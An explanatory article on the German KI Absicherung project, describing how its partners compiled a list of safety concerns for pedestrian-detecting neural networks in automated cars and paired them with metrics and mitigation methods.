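# The KI Absicherung list of deep neural network safety concerns and their mitigations

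## What was KI Absicherung, and why did it need a list of safety concerns?

KI Absicherung (German for "AI assurance") was a German research project on the safety of artificial intelligence in automated cars that ran from July 2019 to June 2022. Its test case was pedestrian detection by a deep neural network (DNN), a layered model whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by a programmer. The partners wanted a method for arguing, with evidence, that such a system is safe enough to use. Their method included a list of "DNN-specific safety concerns", which are underlying problems of deep learning that can make a car's perception unsafe.

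### The project and its partners

The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA), the trade body of the country's car makers and suppliers, initiated the project, and the federal economics ministry funded it, according to *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, Hüger and Mock, 2022). It was one of four projects in the "KI Familie" (AI family), along with KI Delta Learning, KI Data Tooling and KI Wissen. *KI-Familie*, a page of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes the four as separate in focus but closely linked in their work. The family has since grown, and DLR's *Project Safe AI Engineering* describes a later member that again uses pedestrian recognition as its example.

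KI Absicherung was the first of the four to start and the first to finish. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* gives a total budget of €41 million, including €19.2 million of public funding. Volkswagen led the 24 partners, and Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute for data analysis and AI, was deputy leader and scientific coordinator. The other partners included Audi, BMW and Opel, the suppliers Bosch, Continental, Valeo and ZF, several technology firms, and research institutes and universities. Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance* gives 28 partners, which matches the first count if one adds the three external technology firms and the management company that Fraunhofer IAIS lists separately.

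Five subprojects divided the work. Gimm and Schicktanz (2022), in *KI Absicherung*, the German Aerospace Center's final report, set them out:

- Subproject 1 built the pedestrian detectors that the rest of the project would examine.
- Subproject 2 produced synthetic images for training and testing them.
- Subproject 3 assembled a toolkit of known and new methods for measuring and improving the safety of a network.
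- Subproject 4 defined the driving context and the safety goals, planned the tests and worked out the safety argument.
- Subproject 5 handled management and publicity, and kept in touch with standards committees and certification bodies.

According to Valeo's final report, *KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), the project dealt with individual AI functions, while a parallel project, VVM, dealt with the whole chain of functions in an automated vehicle. Nagel describes the central aim as turning the "black box" of a neural network into an ever lighter "grey box" whose behaviour engineers can observe, assess and influence.

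### The task: finding pedestrians in one frame

Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, describes the use case as single-frame pedestrian detection using a camera or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). "Single-frame" means that the detector processes each image or laser scan without using earlier ones. Some work packages went beyond this core task, and Gimm and Schicktanz mention image sequences and the tracking of pedestrians over time.

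The detectors differed in what they produced. Hüger (2021), in *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, lists five types:

- two-dimensional bounding boxes, which are rectangles around each person in the image
- three-dimensional boxes, which also place the person in space
- semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as "road" or "person"
- instance segmentation, which also separates one person from the next
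- pose estimation, which reconstructs the position of the body

In the project's system design, software prepared the camera image before it reached the network and processed the network's output afterwards. The design also included a monitor and a plausibility check to detect errors.

The partners also had to define the detector's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a driving system is designed to operate, such as road types, weather, light and the kinds of objects on the road. The basic setting for KI Absicherung was an urban intersection. Subproject 4 broke this setting down into elements (road users, weather, objects, lighting) and the ways each could vary, and organised these in an ontology, a structured and machine-readable description of a domain.

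Synthetic data fitted this plan well. Engineers can use a simulator to create a scene with a chosen street and lighting and a child half hidden behind a van, and they know exactly where the child is because they put the child there. Subproject 2 built a chain of tools that turned a formal description of a traffic scene into simulated sensor data. It also looked for "corner cases", situations in which the detector fails although one could have expected it to succeed. *SynPeDS* (Stauner, Blank and colleagues, 2022) presents a synthetic dataset for the safety analysis of pedestrian detection, with camera frames and, for some of them, matching lidar data. Whether synthetic images can stand in for real ones was an open question for the project, and Gimm and Schicktanz describe the dataset as a prototype for judging that.

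### What a detector outputs, and why no full specification exists

The output of a DNN is an estimate. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, a paper by four Bosch engineers that became one of the sources of the project's list, describe it as a conditional probability, p(Y = y | X = x). Here x is the input, for instance a camera image, and y is a possible answer, for instance "pedestrian". When the network has to choose among K classes, its last step is usually the softmax function, which converts raw scores z₁ to z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

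p(class k | x) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

To train the network, developers collect N images xᵢ with annotations yᵢ, such as boxes that people have drawn around the pedestrians. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's parameters to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = − Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), summed over all N examples

The loss is low when the network assigns high probability to the annotated answers. Because the loss is a sum over the dataset, a type of pedestrian that appears in only a few images has little influence on it, and a type that appears in none has no influence.

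An engineer can specify what conventional software must do for each permitted input and check the program against that specification. A brake controller, for example, must apply a certain pressure within a certain time after a certain signal. Pedestrian detection can't be specified this way. "Detect every pedestrian" is a clear demand, but the input consists of pixel values, and no one can list all the pixel patterns that show a person, who may be crouching, pushing a pram, or partly hidden by a parked car. Willers and colleagues point out that car makers use deep learning because it can handle problems that resist complete specification. But this means testers have no complete specification to check the network against. They can only compare its output with annotations on a finite sample of images, and good results on that sample don't guarantee a correct result on the next image.

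Engineers also cannot easily reason about which images will cause trouble. The network has only learned correlations between pixel values and annotations, so the images it fails on need not be the ones a person would call difficult, such as those with low sun or a crowded pavement. Willers and colleagues conclude that this hampers standard techniques such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers trace a failure back through the combinations of events that could have produced it. Hüger argues that test driving alone will not make safety plausible either, especially when the software keeps changing through updates.

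### What ISO 26262 covers and what SOTIF adds

The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers first use a hazard analysis and risk assessment to identify vehicle-level hazards and set a safety goal for each. The rest of the standard sets requirements for avoiding and controlling failures that could violate those goals. These failures may be random hardware failures, such as a flipped bit in memory, or systematic failures, such as a programming error that discards every tenth camera frame.

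All this assumes that the function is safe as long as it works as intended. But a pedestrian detector can be unsafe without any fault. The network may return no box for a person on the crossing even though the camera is intact, the processor computes correctly, and the software does exactly what its developers built it to do.

A second standard, ISO 21448, covers this case. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the specification or performance of a fault-free function that can lead to a hazard. For example, the specification is insufficient if it omits the detection of people on electric scooters, and the performance is insufficient if the detector is required to find them but misses them at dusk. The introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety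 of the intended functionality* (2022) lists failure to perceive the environment correctly and lack of robustness to changing inputs among the causes of hazardous behaviour, and adds that they matter particularly for machine learning. The two standards complement each other, and a car that uses a DNN needs both.

For most of the project, KI Absicherung worked with a preliminary 2019 version of ISO 21448. The full standard was published in June 2022, the month the project ended, and ISO has listed it for revision since October 2025.

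SOTIF addressed the right problem but left the partners to work out much of the solution. To apply it, engineers must know a system's limitations and the conditions that expose them. For a radar sensor, physics helps them identify both. For a DNN, they must first decide what kinds of weakness to look for, and Hüger's 2021 overview of standards notes that ISO 26262 then had no defined machine-learning specifics. The project drew up its list of safety concerns to identify those kinds of weakness.

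### Assurance cases and GSN

Safety engineers present their conclusions in an assurance case. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from SCSC, a British association for safety-critical systems, defines this as a "reasoned and compelling argument", backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended in a particular use and setting. An assurance case about safety is also called a safety case.

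Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language for such arguments. The main claim is at the top, as a "goal". A "strategy" explains how it breaks down into smaller goals, and the branches end in "solutions", items of evidence such as test reports. Other boxes record context, such as the ODD. Reviewers can then see which evidence supports which claim, and which claims have no support.

A typical top-level goal in KI Absicherung was that the system detects every relevant pedestrian early enough to brake or swerve. Mock (2021) outlines the risk-based assurance case the project built in *An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions*. Gimm and Schicktanz report that the partners assumed an AI function is hard to defend as safe without additional measures, and that they did not claim to produce a complete safety proof for any actual detector.

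### From a safety concern to a hazard

Willers and colleagues define safety concerns as underlying issues which may negatively affect the safety of a system. KI Absicherung adopted nearly the same wording for DNN-based perception. A concern is thus not yet an error, and it is not a hazard. It stands at the start of a chain, which Schwalbe's slides draw out as far as the hazard. Suppose an automated car approaches an intersection in heavy snowfall while a woman in a pale coat steps off the kerb:

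1. Safety concern: the training data do not represent the real world well, because they contain almost no snow.
2. Functional insufficiency: the network generalises poorly to people in snow. It has had this weakness since training, and all summer nobody noticed.
3. Triggering condition: it snows. A triggering condition (a "triggering event" in the 2019 document) is a circumstance that turns the insufficiency into a wrong output.
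4. Wrong output: the network returns no box for the woman, a "false negative".
5. Hazard: the driving software has no pedestrian to react to, so the car does not brake and keeps heading towards her.

The chain can break at several points. A lidar may pick up the woman independently, or a monitor may detect that the image is unlike anything in the training data and slow the car. But engineers cannot remove the snow, and later safeguards can also fail, so it makes sense to work on the first link as well.

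That first link can differ from case to case. Different concerns could lead to steps 3 to 5 that look identical from the outside, and each concern would need its own mitigation method. A mitigation method is anything done to the data, the network, the tests or the surrounding system to reduce a concern.

| Underlying concern | What went wrong with the woman in the snow | What would help |
|---|---|---|
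| Unrepresentative data | The training set has almost no snow scenes | Add winter scenes and check how often they occur |
| Poor labelling | Snow scenes exist, but annotators overlooked many of the people in them | Correct the labels; more images with the same errors would not help |
| Brittleness | Data and labels are good, but the flakes alter the pixels enough to change the output | Train on disturbed images, or filter the input |
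| Change over time | The data matched the streets at release, but clothing and vehicles have changed since | Watch performance in the field and retrain |
| Unreliable confidence | The network misses her and gives no sign of doubt, so no fallback starts | Improve the uncertainty estimate so that other sensors can take over |

Other concerns prevent engineers from foreseeing the miss but do not cause it. If the test images come from the same drives as the training images, the detector may score well on snow in the laboratory but perform badly on the road, and the remedy is to separate the two sets more cleanly. Willers and colleagues deliberately include such cases by defining a concern as something that either produces a functional insufficiency or makes the safety of the system hard to assess.

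The sorting is even harder because the network is opaque. After a miss, an engineer cannot simply inspect the DNN to see which row of the table applies. Collecting thousands of extra snow scenes is expensive, and the money is wasted if the labels were the problem. The partners therefore needed a metric for each concern, a defined measurement that shows how strongly the concern is present or how well a mitigation method has reduced it.

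## How was the list compiled?

KI Absicherung built its list of safety concerns by merging shorter lists from three 2020 papers. Hüger names the papers under "Based on" on a project slide from September 2021. Each paper has authors from the project's partner companies. The papers list nine, five and four DNN safety problems. The entries came from expert judgement, backed by published research on individual weaknesses. The experts did not document a literature search or a study of real failures.

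### Three lists from 2020

Willers and colleagues at Bosch completed the longest list in January 2020, half a year into the project. They reason that a network has to learn a joint probability distribution p(X, Y), which describes how likely each combination of camera image and correct annotation is in the real world. Nobody knows this distribution, so developers approximate it with a dataset, and the network gives wrong results wherever the approximation is not good enough. Several concerns follow almost directly, because the dataset may differ from real streets at the outset, or the streets may change after release. Others arise because networks map images into high-dimensional spaces that people cannot fully interpret.

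The nine headings do not follow strictly from these two starting points. Two of them, on test data and on metrics, concern how developers measure a network. For each heading the Bosch engineers give a short technical explanation, often with references. Under "Unreliable confidence information", for instance, they cite studies showing that networks tend to be overconfident and that a common type of network can report arbitrarily high confidence for images far from its training data. They distinguish their list from earlier work that derived safety criteria from an abstract top-level goal and, in their view, stayed on a purely functional level.

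A month later came Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (HAD stands for highly automated driving). The authors, from Valeo and Volkswagen, name five "DNN insufficiencies" and sort them by where an engineer would notice them:

- Changes to the input reveal a *lack of generalization*, when images come from a different distribution than the training data, and a *lack of robustness*, when something disturbs the image, such as dirt or squashed insects on the lens.
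- Questions about the inner workings reveal a *lack of explainability*.
- The predictions reveal a *lack of plausibility*, such as pedestrians of impossible size or in impossible places.
- The hardware reveals a *lack of efficiency*, meaning too much computing time or memory.

Efficiency belongs in a list about safety because a car has limited computing hardware, and a network that uses most of it leaves little for a second, redundant one.

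Sämann and colleagues attribute the five insufficiencies to two kinds of cause. They accept "inherited reasons", which lie in the principles of current AI, as given. "Acquired reasons" arise during development, when developers specify the data and the ODD, choose the network design, train the network and postprocess its output. The paper leaves linking particular insufficiencies to particular safety mechanisms for future work.

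The third paper is Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues (2020), *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*. It names four insufficiencies: "black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic, and instability". Schwalbe and colleagues wanted a template for a safety argument, and they set out to systematically break down the safety requirements that such an argument must meet, starting from these four insufficiencies. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) later summarised this work in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. They describe the insufficiencies as intrinsic properties of the algorithms and say that the template calls for two types of evidence, one from detecting and measuring the insufficiencies and one from preventing and mitigating them.

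### The merged list

Hüger sorts the project's concerns into three groups: data-related, related to DNN characteristics, and metric-related. The same three groups appear in one box of the project's diagram of its whole method, which Hüger credits to Mock's 2021 paper. The slides use two concerns as worked examples, "Unreliable Confidence Information of DNNs" and "Brittleness of DNNs", and both repeat headings from the Bosch paper almost word for word. The slides do not spell out the other entries.

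Schwalbe does so in slides from May 2023, almost a year after the project ended. The slides group twelve entries under "Data", "AI Specifics", "Metrics" and "Others". They repeat the project's definition of a safety concern and point to its website, but Schwalbe does not label the twelve entries as the project's official wording. The first column below quotes this version. Hüger does not trace individual entries back to the three papers, so the alignment is based on comparing headings and descriptions.

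| Entry in Schwalbe's 2023 slides | Willers and colleagues | Sämann and colleagues | Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | | | |
| Labeling quality | Dependence on labeling quality (SC-8) | — | — |
| Train/test data separation | Inadequate separation of test and training data (SC-7) | — | — |
| Representativity | Data distribution is not a good approximation of real world (SC-1) | — | — |
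| Inadequate ODD spec. | Partly in SC-1 | ODD specification, as an "acquired reason" | — |
| Distributional shift over time | Distributional shift over time (SC-2) | — | — |
| Unknown behavior in rare critical situations | Unknown behavior in rare critical situations (SC-4) | — | — |
| **AI Specifics** | | | |
| Unreliable confidence information | Unreliable confidence information (SC-5) | Part of lack of plausibility | — |
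| Brittleness | Brittleness of DNNs (SC-6) | Lack of robustness | Instability |
| Incomprehensible behavior | Incomprehensible behavior (SC-3) | Lack of explainability | Black-box nature |
| Insufficient plausibility | — | Lack of plausibility | Incorrect internal logic (nearest match) |
| **Metrics** | | | |
| Safety relevant metric | Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics (SC-9) | — | — |
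| **Others** | | | |
| Lack of algorithmic efficiency | — | Lack of efficiency | — |
| *No entry of its own* | — | Lack of generalization | Simple performance issues |

The project's list is essentially the Bosch list with additions. It keeps all nine Bosch headings, several of them word for word. Plausibility and efficiency come from Sämann and colleagues at Valeo and Volkswagen. The origin of the entry on ODD specification is less certain. Willers and colleagues mention the problem under SC-1, where they warn that a human description of weather, daylight and objects will probably leave out something that matters to the network. Sämann and colleagues include the specification among their acquired reasons. In the merged list, it is a separate concern.

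Some entries also became broader. Schwalbe counts a lack of temporal stability as brittleness, for example when a detector finds a pedestrian in one video frame but misses them in the next. The Bosch text on brittleness covers noise, weather, shifted or rotated images and deliberate attacks, but not this instability. Under labelling, Schwalbe includes wrong or missing "meta-labels", the extra descriptions developers use to sort images into datasets.

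Lack of generalization, the first item on the Valeo and Volkswagen list, has no entry in the KI Absicherung list. Hüger and Schwalbe both draw "insufficient generalization capability" instead as the functional insufficiency that safety concerns produce. This makes sense, since a network may generalise badly because of unrepresentative data, bad labels or a changed world, and the list has an entry for each of these. "Simple performance issues" was probably dropped for the same reason, as many of the twelve concerns could explain poor performance.

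### What the project documented about its method

The published papers show a small group of specialists working closely together. Shervin Raafatnia of Bosch co-wrote the nine-item and four-item papers. Timo Sämann of Valeo led the five-item paper and co-wrote the four-item one. In the four-item paper, Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues cite the other two and thank Willers, Hüger and Schlicht, who worked on them. They also acknowledge funding from KI Absicherung and thank its consortium.

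This record does not include the rule for merging. Hüger does not explain what an entry needed to get onto the list, who could propose or reject one, or why some items from the source papers moved or disappeared. The list was probably compiled through expert analysis, comments from partners and a merger of the results, but the last two steps are inferred from the overlapping authorship and the finished list.

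Internal documents may contain more detail on how the list was compiled. Nagel's final report for Valeo refers to a project result, E4.2.5, that set out "atomic aspects" of the safety argument, and to another, E4.2.6, in which the partners identified and consolidated metrics for those aspects. The partners therefore consolidated related material formally, but these references do not show whether they derived the concerns themselves as formally.

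Willers and colleagues and Sämann and colleagues do not describe a systematic literature review, in which researchers fix search terms and selection rules in advance and extract every reported problem. Nor do they describe a systematic analysis of failures, in which researchers collect many cases where working detectors missed a pedestrian, trace each miss to its cause and count the causes. The twelve entries therefore have no order of importance. An engineer can learn from the list that poor labels and brittleness both matter, but not which causes more missed pedestrians.

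The overlap between the papers' authors also weakens the evidence from agreement between the lists. All three papers mention opacity and sensitivity to small disturbances. If three independent teams had listed these concerns, that would be reasonable evidence that any competent team would, but here the agreement partly reflects the same people writing and reading each other's work. The case for these entries rests more on the technical research behind them, which is substantial for sensitivity to small disturbances in particular.

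### A systematic search, and the objection to it

Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019), from the software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE and the sensor maker SICK, had already tried the first kind of derivation. In *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, they carried out a mapping study, a review that classifies and counts what a field's papers contain. They asked what challenges arise in using neural networks in safety-critical applications, and what methods exist to overcome them.

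The team revised its search terms over 13 rounds and ran the final query in September 2018 on Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed publications. A paper had to mention neural networks or a related technique, safety or certification, and a challenge, problem or risk. The query returned 885 documents. Five researchers first judged 50 of them together to agree on the criteria, and then pairs of researchers screened the whole set by title and, where necessary, abstract, which left 185. Three researchers checked the full texts and kept 43 papers. They dropped 28 of the 185 (about 15 per cent) because they could not obtain the text. The team then marked relevant passages in the remaining papers with analysis software, grouped them into clusters, and asked senior experts whether the clusters were plausible.

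The result was ten challenges and 54 methods. Some of the challenges resemble entries on the project's list, including interpretability, suitably distributed training data, noisy real-world data and robustness against adversarial attacks (deliberate manipulation of the input). Others, such as "Verification and Validation of ANN", "Runtime Safety" and "Assurance of Safety-related Properties", are engineering tasks. The literature linked 19 of the methods to verification and validation, but only one to adversarial attacks.

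Willers and colleagues object that the validity of this study's list, and the effectiveness of the methods mapped to it, remain to be shown. They are right about effectiveness, and Adler and colleagues also leave open whether the methods address the challenges well enough. The objection to the list is harder to accept from Willers and colleagues, because their own Bosch paper offers no validation of its nine entries. Readers also have less means of checking how those entries were chosen, since they came from a discussion among four engineers that cannot be repeated, unlike this study's Scopus query.

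Still, the Bosch engineers had reason to want a different kind of list. "Inadequate separation of test and training data" names a specific fault that someone can fix, while "Verification and Validation" only indicates that testing a network is difficult. The Fraunhofer and SICK researchers had tried to collect such deeper explanations, using a code in their software for "characteristics", the properties of networks that give rise to the challenges. They dropped the code from the analysis because the papers rarely mentioned such properties and even more rarely connected them to a specific challenge. It seems, then, that a search of the safety literature in 2018 could not have supplied a list of root causes.

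The two approaches also missed different things. The ten challenges have no heading for change over time, unreliable confidence, or metrics that ignore safety. They include the separation of training and test data only as a method, although the Bosch engineers saw that developers often do it badly. The search terms may explain part of this. They would not have found a machine-learning paper on overconfident networks that never mentions safety or certification, but a specialist would know it anyway. The search did find "Convergence of ANN", the problem that training can get stuck on a poor solution, while none of the project's twelve entries deals with the training process.

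### Missing properties or underlying causes?

Abrecht and colleagues, four Bosch engineers who later revised the list, objected to one of its sources, the five insufficiencies of Sämann and colleagues. They argued that these describe properties a network lacks, while a list of safety concerns should describe the causes of a network's insufficiencies. Two of the four, Abrecht and Raafatnia, had co-written the original Bosch list, so they were defending their own approach as well as refining it.

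Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian four metres tall. "Insufficient plausibility" describes this output correctly and suggests a useful safeguard, a check that rejects impossible sizes. It does not explain why the network made the error. The engineers may have trained it on badly drawn boxes or on too few images of people close to the camera. The objection therefore also applies to the project's list, which adopted plausibility and efficiency as concerns. Abrecht and colleagues accept that a late prediction can do the same damage as a wrong one, but they treat speed as a property to evaluate and not as a separate source of insufficiency.

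The criticism is only partly fair to the original paper. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger did separate insufficiencies from their causes, which they called inherited and acquired reasons. But they described the causes only briefly, naming stages of development such as "training" without saying what tends to go wrong there. The merger then kept the insufficiencies and dropped most of the causes.

The Bosch list does not strictly follow the distinction either. "Brittleness of DNNs" and "lack of robustness" name the same property, and an engineer could ask what makes a network brittle just as they could ask what makes its output implausible. "Incomprehensible behavior" is on the list because it makes safety hard to assess, which the Bosch definition of a concern expressly allows. What counts as a source depends on how far back an engineer wants to trace the problem. The twelve entries range from bad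 labels, which are close to a root cause, to implausible output, which is close to the final error.

### How complete can such a list be?

Willers and colleagues write that before a company releases a driving system, it needs a comprehensive argument that all safety-related concerns "are identified, understood and mitigated". Expert judgement can support the weaker claim that the listed problems are real and that developers who ignore them are being careless. It cannot show that the list is complete, because experts can only include weaknesses that they or other researchers have already noticed.

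Sämann and colleagues make the strongest claim to completeness. They write that their five categories give "comprehensive coverage" of DNN insufficiencies, though they add that their overall strategy is not a comprehensive one for industry to adopt as it stands. They argue that the categories cover the input, the inside, the output and the hardware, and it is hard to think of anywhere else a weakness could appear. But categories that cover all these places can still leave out a particular weakness. For example, a network may miss pedestrians in images very similar to its training data because annotators overlooked the same sort of pedestrian in that data. Sämann and colleagues define lack of generalization by a difference between the new data and the training data, and there is no such difference here. Nothing has disturbed the image, and an empty street is a plausible output. The miss therefore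 fits none of the five categories well, whereas the Bosch list has a heading for this problem.

These gaps are the best argument for merging the lists, but they also suggest that the merged list is incomplete. The Bosch engineers left out efficiency, and the Valeo and Volkswagen authors left out labels. Since two expert teams in the same project each missed something the other thought important, another team would probably have found more. When Abrecht and colleagues later revised the nine Bosch concerns, they added one on the model-building process, explaining that the original had treated training as a black box.

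Engineers who base a safety argument on the list can therefore collect evidence for each of the twelve entries and still need a separate reason to believe that twelve are enough. The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, helps somewhat because it does not depend on a list of causes. As Abrecht and colleagues describe it, the standard requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep monitoring vehicles in the field. These checks test how the system behaves, so they can expose a dangerous weakness that no expert listed. But they work poorly for rare events. Willers and colleagues point out that capturing rare critical scenarios by chance would take a practically impossible number of driving hours.

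## How were concerns paired with metrics and mitigation methods?

Willers and colleagues made the first pairing, matching the nine concerns on their Bosch list with ten "mitigation approaches" in a summary table. KI Absicherung later placed a safety requirement and a metric between a concern and the method meant to reduce it. The project could lay out this chain for brittleness by September 2021, but the partners were still connecting requirements to concerns for the list as a whole in the project's last six months.

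### The Bosch table

The ten approaches are a mixture of working rules, test procedures and research topics:

- data acquisition strategy: specify what the dataset must contain, then check the recordings against the specification
- reliable confidence output: bring the network's stated confidence into line with how often it is right
- gray-box methods: make visible which parts of an image led to a prediction
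- threat models and defences: decide what an attacker could plausibly do, then protect the network against it
- testing: aim tests at known difficulties, and collect random field data to find unknown ones
- analysis of test results: look for patterns in the errors, and in correct answers that the network was unsure of, while development continues
- data partitioning guidelines: keep test images independent of training images
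- labelling guidelines: fix how annotators label, and check that they follow the rules
- safety-based evaluation: score the network on the errors that could endanger someone
- continuous updating: collect new data from cars in use, retrain the network offline and install the new version

The table below keeps all the links of the original and shortens the names.

| Safety concern | Mitigation approaches | Links |
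|---|---|---|
| Data do not approximate the real world well (SC-1) | Data acquisition strategy; reliable confidence output; testing; analysis of test results; labelling guidelines | 5 |
| Distributional shift over time (SC-2) | Reliable confidence output; continuous updating | 2 |
| Incomprehensible behaviour (SC-3) | Gray-box methods | 1 |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations (SC-4) | Data acquisition strategy; reliable confidence output; testing; analysis of test results; continuous updating | 5 |
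| Unreliable confidence information (SC-5) | Reliable confidence output; gray-box methods; testing | 3 |
| Brittleness (SC-6) | Reliable confidence output; threat models and defences; testing; analysis of test results; continuous updating | 5 |
| Inadequate separation of test and training data (SC-7) | Data partitioning guidelines | 1 |
| Dependence on labelling quality (SC-8) | Labelling guidelines | 1 |
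| Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics (SC-9) | Safety-based evaluation | 1 |

The Bosch engineers marked 24 of the 90 possible pairs of concerns and approaches. Reliable confidence output is paired with five concerns, more than any other approach, and testing is paired with four. Reliable confidence output is so widely useful because it lets the rest of the car respond to a weakness that the engineers have not removed. A network that reports low confidence at a snowy crossing may still have missed a woman in a pale coat, but the car can now rely more on its lidar, brake, or hand over to the driver. Willers and colleagues concede that confidence information may not help with the perception problem itself, but they value it because established safety techniques depend on it.

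Five rows rely on this one approach, so a flaw in it would weaken several of them together. They therefore provide less protection than five independent safeguards would. Networks can be most overconfident on images far from their training data, and unrepresentative data, change over time and rare situations all tend to produce such images. Willers and colleagues also say it is an open question how to determine whether a confidence measure is reliable enough for automated driving.

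Four concerns in the table have a single approach each: incomprehensible behaviour, data separation, labelling, and metrics that ignore safety. The number of approaches is a poor measure of how hard a concern is to deal with. Separating the data mostly takes discipline, and a team can solve much of the problem by recording its test images on different days and in different places, as the paper suggests. Incomprehensible behaviour is much harder. Willers and colleagues see hardly any prospect of turning the black box into a white box in the foreseeable future, and they write that gray-box methods cannot support an analytical safety evaluation. Engineers would also have to show that the explanations are trustworthy.

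Three of the table's links are not explained in the passages on the methods. The table pairs testing with unreliable confidence, but the passage on testing mentions only unrepresentative data, rare situations and brittleness. The links between the analysis of test results and unrepresentative data, and between continuous updating and brittleness, are also unexplained. All three links are plausible. For example, engineers use a test dataset to compute calibration error, which measures how far a network's confidence departs from its accuracy, so testing can help show whether that confidence is reliable.

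The approaches also depend on one another, which a table of pairs cannot show. Field tests need data collected according to the acquisition strategy. The analysis of test results works best when every image carries extra annotations, such as the weather, which a team would request in the labelling guidelines. A developer who skips those guidelines therefore also weakens the defence against rare situations and brittleness, although neither concern's row mentions labelling.

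### From a concern to evidence

The table goes straight from a problem to a remedy. It gives an engineer no way to find out whether the remedy has worked. Hüger presented the project's answer in September 2021 under the heading "Identify, Measure & Counteract", with brittleness as the full example:

1. Concern: brittleness. Small disturbances of the image can change the network's output.
2. Requirement: robustness, which Hüger defines as performance "even under reasonable perturbations". The definition of the ODD, an analysis of the data and the sensor specifications determine which perturbations are reasonable.
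3. Metric: performance under corruption. Engineers disturb the test images and measure how well the detector still works.
4. Methods: for example AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of altered images, or a Wiener filter, which cleans each image before it reaches the network.
5. Evidence: the effectiveness of the method, as measured by the metric.

Suppose a detector finds 92 of 100 pedestrians in clear images but only 61 when engineers add artificial fog to the same images. After retraining with AugMix, it finds 91 in clear images and 78 in fog. These invented figures would be evidence that AugMix improves detection in fog and barely reduces it in clear weather. Whether 78 is enough depends on the requirement, which has to include a number that somebody has justified from the risk to people on the road.

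Step 2 requires the most judgement. A developer who counts only light fog as "reasonable" will meet the requirement easily, but may never meet it if dense fog at night is included. Tying the choice to the ODD and the sensor specifications limits this freedom, because a reviewer can ask why a car approved for winter driving was not tested with snow.

The two methods in step 4 also deal with different disturbances. Hüger reports that AugMix was evaluated on 14 kinds of "real-world" corruption that were not used in training, and lists better robustness and generalisation among its advantages. The Wiener filter is a defence against adversarial attacks. Good results on the 14 corruptions would not be evidence of resistance to an attacker, so "performance under corruption" has to be split into a separate metric for each type of disturbance. One concern in the list can therefore lead to several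 requirements, each with its own metric and evidence.

### How the project assigned metrics

The partners had to know what they could measure before they could fill in such chains for other concerns. In early 2020, Sämann and colleagues had sorted metrics into four classes. Prediction quality metrics compare the network's output with annotations. Efficiency metrics record running time, memory and the number of operations. Data metrics assess the dataset, for instance how much of the ODD it covers. "Safety metrics", in their narrow use of the term, use information from inside the network, such as maps of its uncertainty.

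The four classes were very unevenly developed. Sämann and colleagues named several established measures of prediction quality, but they wrote that researchers had hardly studied safety metrics, and they knew of no solid way to measure coverage of the input space. Yet of the first four entries in the Bosch list, all but incomprehensible behaviour concern the fit between a dataset and the world, for which coverage is an obvious measure.

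In the report for Valeo, Nagel describes how two subprojects approached the task from opposite ends. Subproject 3, which assembled the toolkit of methods, started from the metrics. By December 2019 several partners, mainly Valeo, had drawn a graph of the available performance indicators that filled about 16 A4 pages. In the first half of 2020 they added a GSN structure and a modified list of network insufficiencies.

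Subproject 4 started from the safety argument and looked for metrics that could provide evidence for its requirements. Because the argument was still preliminary in the first half of 2020, the team took safety requirements from a 2020 conference paper by Lydia Gauerhof of Bosch, who presented the work to the partners that June. Valeo set up an overview and entered the first metrics.

The first trial on the project's own material followed in the second half of 2020. The team tested a monitor built on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images and tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. It chose two metrics specific to this monitor, the reconstruction error and the likelihood of the compressed image. It also considered more general metrics, including rates of missed and false detections, the correlation between the monitor and the detector, and measures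 of occlusion, noise, adversarial attacks and ODD coverage. Nagel notes that the trial covered only a small part of the safety argument.

While working on metrics in 2021, the team found that some requirements were unclear or repeated one another. Valeo proposed splitting them into "atomic aspects", each containing a single safety aspect in terms as concrete as possible. A hypothetical requirement that a detector must work "in rain and at night" covers two aspects, and a single score could hide a failure in one of them. By December 2021 the partners had agreed on a final set of aspects. Valeo then led discussions that reconciled the proposed metrics with feedback from the method developers in subproject 3, which completed the assignment.

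The project attached its metrics to parts of requirements, and only indirectly to the safety concerns. Nagel reports that the relation between the requirements and the concerns was still an open question in the first half of 2022. Valeo solved this by describing scenarios that lead to a loss and naming in each the concern that causes it, the triggering event, the possible consequences and the requirement that would prevent it. Meeting the requirement then counts as mitigating the concern. Hüger's five-step chain had therefore been available as a model for months before the partners settled how its first two steps should connect in general.

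Starting from requirements made the partners ask first what they needed to know, whereas a team that starts from a catalogue of metrics will be tempted to measure whatever is easy to measure. However, the connection to the concerns came late, when little time remained to try it out across the list.

The partners discussed using cross-validation for their benchmark. This method trains and tests a network repeatedly on different splits of the data, so that the result does not depend on one lucky split. They decided against it because it would have taken too much computing time.

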